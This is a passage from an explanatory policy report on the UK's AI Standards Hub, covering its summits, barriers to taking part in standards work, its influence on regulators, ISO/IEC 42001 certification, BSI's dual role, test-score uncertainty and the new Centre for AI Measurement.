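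Neither summit has an obvious result beyond discussion. The Hub published recordings of both. In Glasgow, the organisers designed one session to gather evidence on gaps in AI assurance and another to help shape recommendations for policymakers, but the Hub's summit pages include no resulting report, joint commitment or proposal for a standard. The Hub did announce in March 2026 that UKAS had joined its partnership, but that was a change to the Hub itself. Meetings can still matter, because a delegate who knows the people on other national committees will find it easier to win support for a draft. Nobody seems to have tried to trace such effects.

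### Who gets to take part?

Anyone with relevant expertise can in principle contribute to a standard, but organisations that can pay somebody to do the work have an advantage. An expert may spend years reading drafts, answering comments and attending meetings, usually without payment from the SDO. A large technology company can make this part of an employee's job, while a charity or a ten-person firm may have to give up other work to take part. ISO also charges 181 Swiss francs for a copy of its transparency standard. Poorer countries face the same problem on a larger scale, because they need enough experts to form a national committee before they can take a considered position.

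The Turing acknowledged much of this on the Hub's behalf in its 2025 Paris Peace Forum listing, where it called for more participation from civil society, more human rights expertise and perspectives from all parts of the world. The Hub has tried to address these gaps with free courses, a free database, workshops for newcomers and places on its platforms. In London, speakers from Kenya's standards bureau, Brazil's software association and a pan-African digital rights group discussed participation and human rights. The Glasgow programme included a speaker from the African Union's development agency but no session specifically on global participation.

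Critics can reasonably doubt that any of this changes who makes the decisions. A course in London or online does not give a Kenyan engineer or a British charity a vote in SC 42, or pay for their time.

Committees settle most of a standard's text before the vote, so someone who attends with a well-argued amendment can change the standard even without a vote. One person interviewed for the 2023 evaluation similarly said that training like the Hub's helped people do more than "just turning up and casting a vote".

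This reply is fairly convincing for British newcomers who have the time, because they can comment through BSI or apply to join its committee. It is less convincing for those who don't, and least convincing for people in countries without an active national committee. The partners seem to have understood that money was part of the problem, since they suggested to Taylor and colleagues that funders could reimburse travel within the UK and that the Hub could offer fellowships for taking part in standards development. A fellowship would probably help a small charity more than another introductory course, but it would also cost much more per person, and the Hub does not appear to have set one up.

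### How other countries do it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can influence standards more directly than the Hub because it produces its own technical material. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in 2023, and develops measurements and tests for AI systems. American experts can take that work into an international committee as a starting point. The Hub has no comparable body of work. Its closest equivalents are NPL's research on measurement and, for EN 304 223, a code that DSIT wrote.

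The Standards Council of Canada runs national programmes on AI and data governance, which encourage participation, and also represents the country in ISO. In the UK, the Hub encourages participation and BSI represents the country. The British arrangement has the advantage of bringing in the Turing's researchers and NPL's scientists, but people who comment through the Hub depend on BSI to take their views further.

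During the pilot, the Hub made contact with both organisations, as well as with the German technology association VDE and bodies in Taiwan and Singapore. Speakers from NIST and the Canadian council appeared at both summits. Some of those consulted for the evaluation suggested creating an international network of such programmes, with the Hub as its secretariat. The summits seem to be the closest the Hub has come to this.

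### Has it given the UK a stronger voice?

The 2023 evaluation is the main source on what users thought of the Hub's international influence, but it contains an error on this point. Taylor and colleagues print two different results for the same statement, that the Hub was helping the UK AI community to have "an internationally recognised voice" that informs how AI standards develop. The first result shows just under 67% of 24 respondents agreeing, and the second shows 56% of 25.

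The questionnaire had three nearly identical statements, about a British voice that informs standards development, market behaviour and policy decisions respectively. One of the two results probably belongs to the second or third statement, and the evaluators copied the wrong wording above it. Their summary gives 67% as the result for standards development, which may be right, but readers can't confirm this from the report.

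The difference is only a few people, 16 out of 24 compared with 14 out of 25. Both figures also come from a small, self-selected sample and depend on the evaluation's generous definition of agreement.

The partners and DSIT were more confident than the users about the Hub's international influence. DSIT reported significant interest from foreign governments, and the partners agreed that the Hub had already had international influence. The users knew less about the Hub's work abroad, and interviewees thought it was too early to call the Hub an established international leader. Some were also unsure whether they should use their own resources to take part directly in international committees. Taylor and colleagues advised DSIT and the partners to explain who was responsible for what, and suggested that DSIT connect the Hub's work with the British delegations to SDO meetings.

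## What part does the Hub play in UK regulation and AI assurance?

The Hub's influence in the UK depends on how regulators and companies use standards. The UK has no general AI law that specifies which standards they must follow. Regulators can encourage companies to use a standard, and companies can pay someone to check that they comply with it.

### Standards in place of an AI law

The government set out this policy in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It listed five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It created no new AI regulator, as *Part 1* of the law firm RPC's guide explains, and left existing regulators to interpret the principles in their own fields.

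The principles are too broad to follow without more detail. A bank that wants to be "appropriately" transparent must still decide what to tell a rejected loan applicant and how to check that the explanation matches what its model did. Standards can supply definitions, lists of information to disclose and testing methods.

The government suggested that regulators use standards in layers. They would start with standards that apply to AI in any sector, such as those on risk management, then add standards on particular problems such as bias, and finally technical standards for their sector. A company selling diagnostic software to hospitals might therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, ISO/IEC 12792 for transparency and a medical device standard for the product.

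This saves each regulator from inventing its own terms and lets companies reuse much of the same work across sectors. A standard can specify, for example, how to measure the difference in a bank's error rates between men and women. But how large a difference is acceptable is partly a legal and political question, which a committee of technical experts has no mandate to answer.

The policy also requires regulators to know which standards exist, and the Hub could help with that. The government mentioned the Hub in the white paper and, according to Taylor and colleagues, in two other major policy documents of the time. RPC notes that later government guidance expected regulators to consider the available technical standards on transparency. Officials saw the Hub as part of their approach, but this doesn't show how much regulators used it.

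The basic arrangement has stayed in place through two changes of prime minister, but it is under pressure. In September 2026 a government spokesperson warned that the current rules might not be enough as AI becomes more capable, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

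Ministers have so far resisted a general AI law. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wanted international agreement first, and hoped the G20 countries would adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. He gave no timetable for an AI bill (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that acting alone could restrict Britain's access to foreign technology (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

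Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government has sought one narrower power, proposing a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. For most companies using AI, though, the rules are still existing law plus whatever standards they choose or their regulator recommends.

### The forum for regulators

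Early in the pilot, the Hub's partners held two roundtables with regulators and surveyed them. The regulators said their main problems were that they had too little time to influence standards and didn't understand them well enough. In response, the partners set up the AI Standards Forum for UK Regulators, which was meant to meet regularly.

The forum met three times during the pilot. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of participants grew from 21 to 71, and they came from 25 regulatory bodies. That is broad coverage for six months, and it suits a policy that depends on regulators in every sector, though it is an average of fewer than three people per regulator. A few briefings can improve officials' knowledge of standards, but they can't give them more time to sit on committees.

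The Hub does not appear to have published attendance figures or results for the forum since then. Regulators also discuss these subjects elsewhere. Four of the largest (the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom) work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Christopher Thomas, a researcher from the Hub, spoke at the DRCF's *Standardising AI Webinar*, where the main themes included the need for more diverse participation and for standards that aren't too burdensome.

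The DRCF also runs a group in which regulators share skills in auditing AI. In March 2026, according to the DRCF, the group's members discussed how to use their formal powers to demand information about the AI systems that regulated firms use. This is closer to a regulator's daily work than a briefing on standards. The Hub's forum may matter more to regulators outside the DRCF, some of which have been slower to respond to AI, according to *AI regulation in the UK*, a review by the law firm Bird & Bird.

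No regulator appears to have said publicly that the forum influenced a decision. A regulator could have learned of a standard there and later cited it in guidance, but outsiders would not know unless the regulator said so. Some people interviewed for the 2023 evaluation saw only an indirect link between the Hub and government policy, because the Hub was new and other groups were also advising on AI.

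### How a standard becomes a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest example of how a standard can lead to AI assurance. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To meet the standard, it has to adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks and the effects on applicants, keep records, and correct problems it finds. A certification body then sends auditors, who read the documents, interview staff and check a sample of the records. The company has to fix any serious failures they find before it can get a certificate.

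UKAS, in turn, checks the certifiers, partly by observing their audits. According to UKAS, in September 2025 it was observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India, and had formed a technical committee to decide what makes a good AI management audit. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and another 12 had applied. BSI was the first to be accredited, in January 2026.

The Hub became involved much earlier, holding a workshop on ISO/IEC 42001 for certification bodies during the pilot, more than eight months before ISO and IEC published the standard. Certifiers are useful to consult on a draft because they can point out requirements that an auditor couldn't check. Taylor and colleagues say that the Hub's joint workshops with certification bodies let people join the standards process earlier than usual, but do not report any change to the text. The Hub and the AIQI Consortium later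 held a webinar on checking AI systems against standards. UKAS also worked with the consortium to develop its accreditation.

A buyer can't tell from the certificate how often the recruitment software wrongly rejects a good candidate. The auditors check that the company has a sensible process for setting an acceptable error rate and acting when the software exceeds it, but the company largely chooses the rate, so two certified companies could choose very different ones. A certificate may also cover only part of a business, and the company may replace its model between audits.

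UKAS blurred this distinction when it announced BSI's accreditation, describing ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles" (UKAS). A company that follows the standard should be more likely to notice and fix a dangerous system, but the standard can't ensure that the system is safe. The certificate is still useful to a buyer who can't examine the supplier's procedures, because somebody competent has examined them.

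### BSI's two roles

BSI helps to write standards as the national standards body and earns money by certifying companies against them. Its auditors may be lenient to keep a customer, which is a risk with any certifier paid by the companies it audits. BSI may also favour standards it can sell certification for.

Accreditation is the main safeguard against lenient audits. UKAS accredits certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires them to manage threats to their impartiality and bars them from advising clients on the management systems they certify. BSI, which is accredited, also carries out certification through a separate company, BSI Assurance UK Ltd. Competition is a weaker safeguard, because customers can choose their certifier and some may pick the one they expect to be easiest.

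These safeguards apply to BSI's audits, not to its work for the Hub. UKAS does not check whether the Hub gives enough prominence to free guidance, or to standards that nobody certifies. This matters more now that BSI and NPL are taking over the Hub's leadership. They could reduce the concern by publishing how they choose which standards and events to promote.

BSI's commercial interest in AI is also growing. In October 2026 it launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). These schemes could tell buyers more about individual products than ISO/IEC 42001 does. However, BSI's January accreditation was for certifying management systems, so buyers should ask whether UKAS has separately accredited the scheme they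 are considering.

### Why a test score needs an uncertainty

Finding out how well a particular system works requires testing it, and NPL's expertise is in making such tests reliable. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that look for a disease in scans. Each supplier tests its tool on a separate sample of 200 similar scans. Tool A classifies 180 correctly (90%) and tool B 186 (93%).

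Tool B looks better, but the samples are too small to show which tool is more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 percentage points in favour of A to 8.5 in favour of B. If the suppliers had tested 2,000 scans each and got the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 4.7 points in favour of B, and the hospital could be fairly confident that B was better on scans like these.

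The hospital also needs to know the conditions of the test. Suppose that tool B correctly classifies 93% of diseased patients and 93% of healthy ones, and that half the patients in the test had the disease. Then 93% of the patients it flagged in the test had the disease. Now suppose the hospital uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The tool will correctly flag 93 of those 100, but it will also flag 693 healthy people. Only about 12% of the people it flags will have the disease, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

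Other conditions can change the accuracy itself, such as a different scanner or doctors who check the tool's results less carefully. Crick (2026) writes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user needs to know how far the results apply in their own setting. A standard can help by specifying what suppliers must report alongside a score.

### The Centre for AI Measurement

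The government has given NPL much more money for this work. In January 2026 it announced the Centre for AI Measurement, with NPL in charge. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to DSIT's procurement notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). This is about £2.6 million a year, roughly the rate at which the government funded the Hub's pilot, but for four years instead of six months. DSIT gave NPL the contract without a competition, on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative.

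The Centre's job is to develop ways of testing AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and to help companies develop and check new assurance products. In September 2026 it asked assurance firms, developers, buyers, regulators and standards bodies what they couldn't test and where public support would help. The call for evidence closed on 9 October, and the Centre planned to use the answers to decide which problems to tackle first.

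NPL officially launched the Centre on 10 November. Several of the people involved know the Hub well, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. Stacie Hoffmann, who heads the Centre, previously oversaw the Hub at DSIT. Paul Duncan, who was due to speak at the launch about putting measurement protocols into practice, has led NPL's technical work for the Hub since 2022. Their experience should make it easier for the Centre to turn its methods into proposals for standards, although it is too early to expect any proposals.

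### Partners or replacements?

The Centre is one of several newer bodies working on AI assurance. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, set out the government's plans to expand the market for independent checks on AI. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. DSIT thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

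The roadmap included an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the Centre is part of the fund. If NPL's whole contract is paid from the fund, little will be left for anyone else, but the procurement notice doesn't give the share that the fund covers.

The government also promised to make assurance more of a profession. In June 2026 it launched a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. In its first year, the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs require, and work out what information assurance providers need from their clients. It hopes this will lead to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). This certification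 would be for individuals, unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which go to organisations. The techUK article describes roles for BCS, NPL, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and techUK itself, but none for the Hub.

AISI is the government body that tests the most advanced models. It is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, partly for "developing technical standards" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to play a central role in the whole British assurance industry. AISI would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in sensitive areas, and UKAS would then recognise the firms that met them. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit.

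On paper, most of this complements the Hub. The Hub doesn't test models, accredit certifiers or license auditors, and none of the new bodies has the specific job of getting more British people onto standards committees. The government does not seem to have said that any of them will replace the Hub.

In practice, the Hub's work overlaps somewhat with that of other bodies. DSIT's contract also requires the Centre to coordinate knowledge-sharing across the assurance sector and with international partners, which is close to what the Hub does through its events. The DRCF's group covers some of the same ground as the Hub's forum for regulators, and the consortium may produce training requirements that are too advanced for the Hub's introductory courses to meet. Since NPL runs the Centre and is about to help lead the Hub, it could combine their events so that the same experts aren't asked to attend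 twice. It could also end up prioritising the Centre, which has a four-year contract, over the Hub, which has no published budget.

AISI's work on standards could help the Hub more than any of this. Few standards experts have as much experience of testing advanced models as AISI, so it could supply some of the technical material the Hub lacks. The Hub could bring AISI's researchers together with the people who draft standards, as it did with DSIT's code on AI security. HM Treasury did not say whether AISI would take its standards to ISO or ETSI, or publish them itself.
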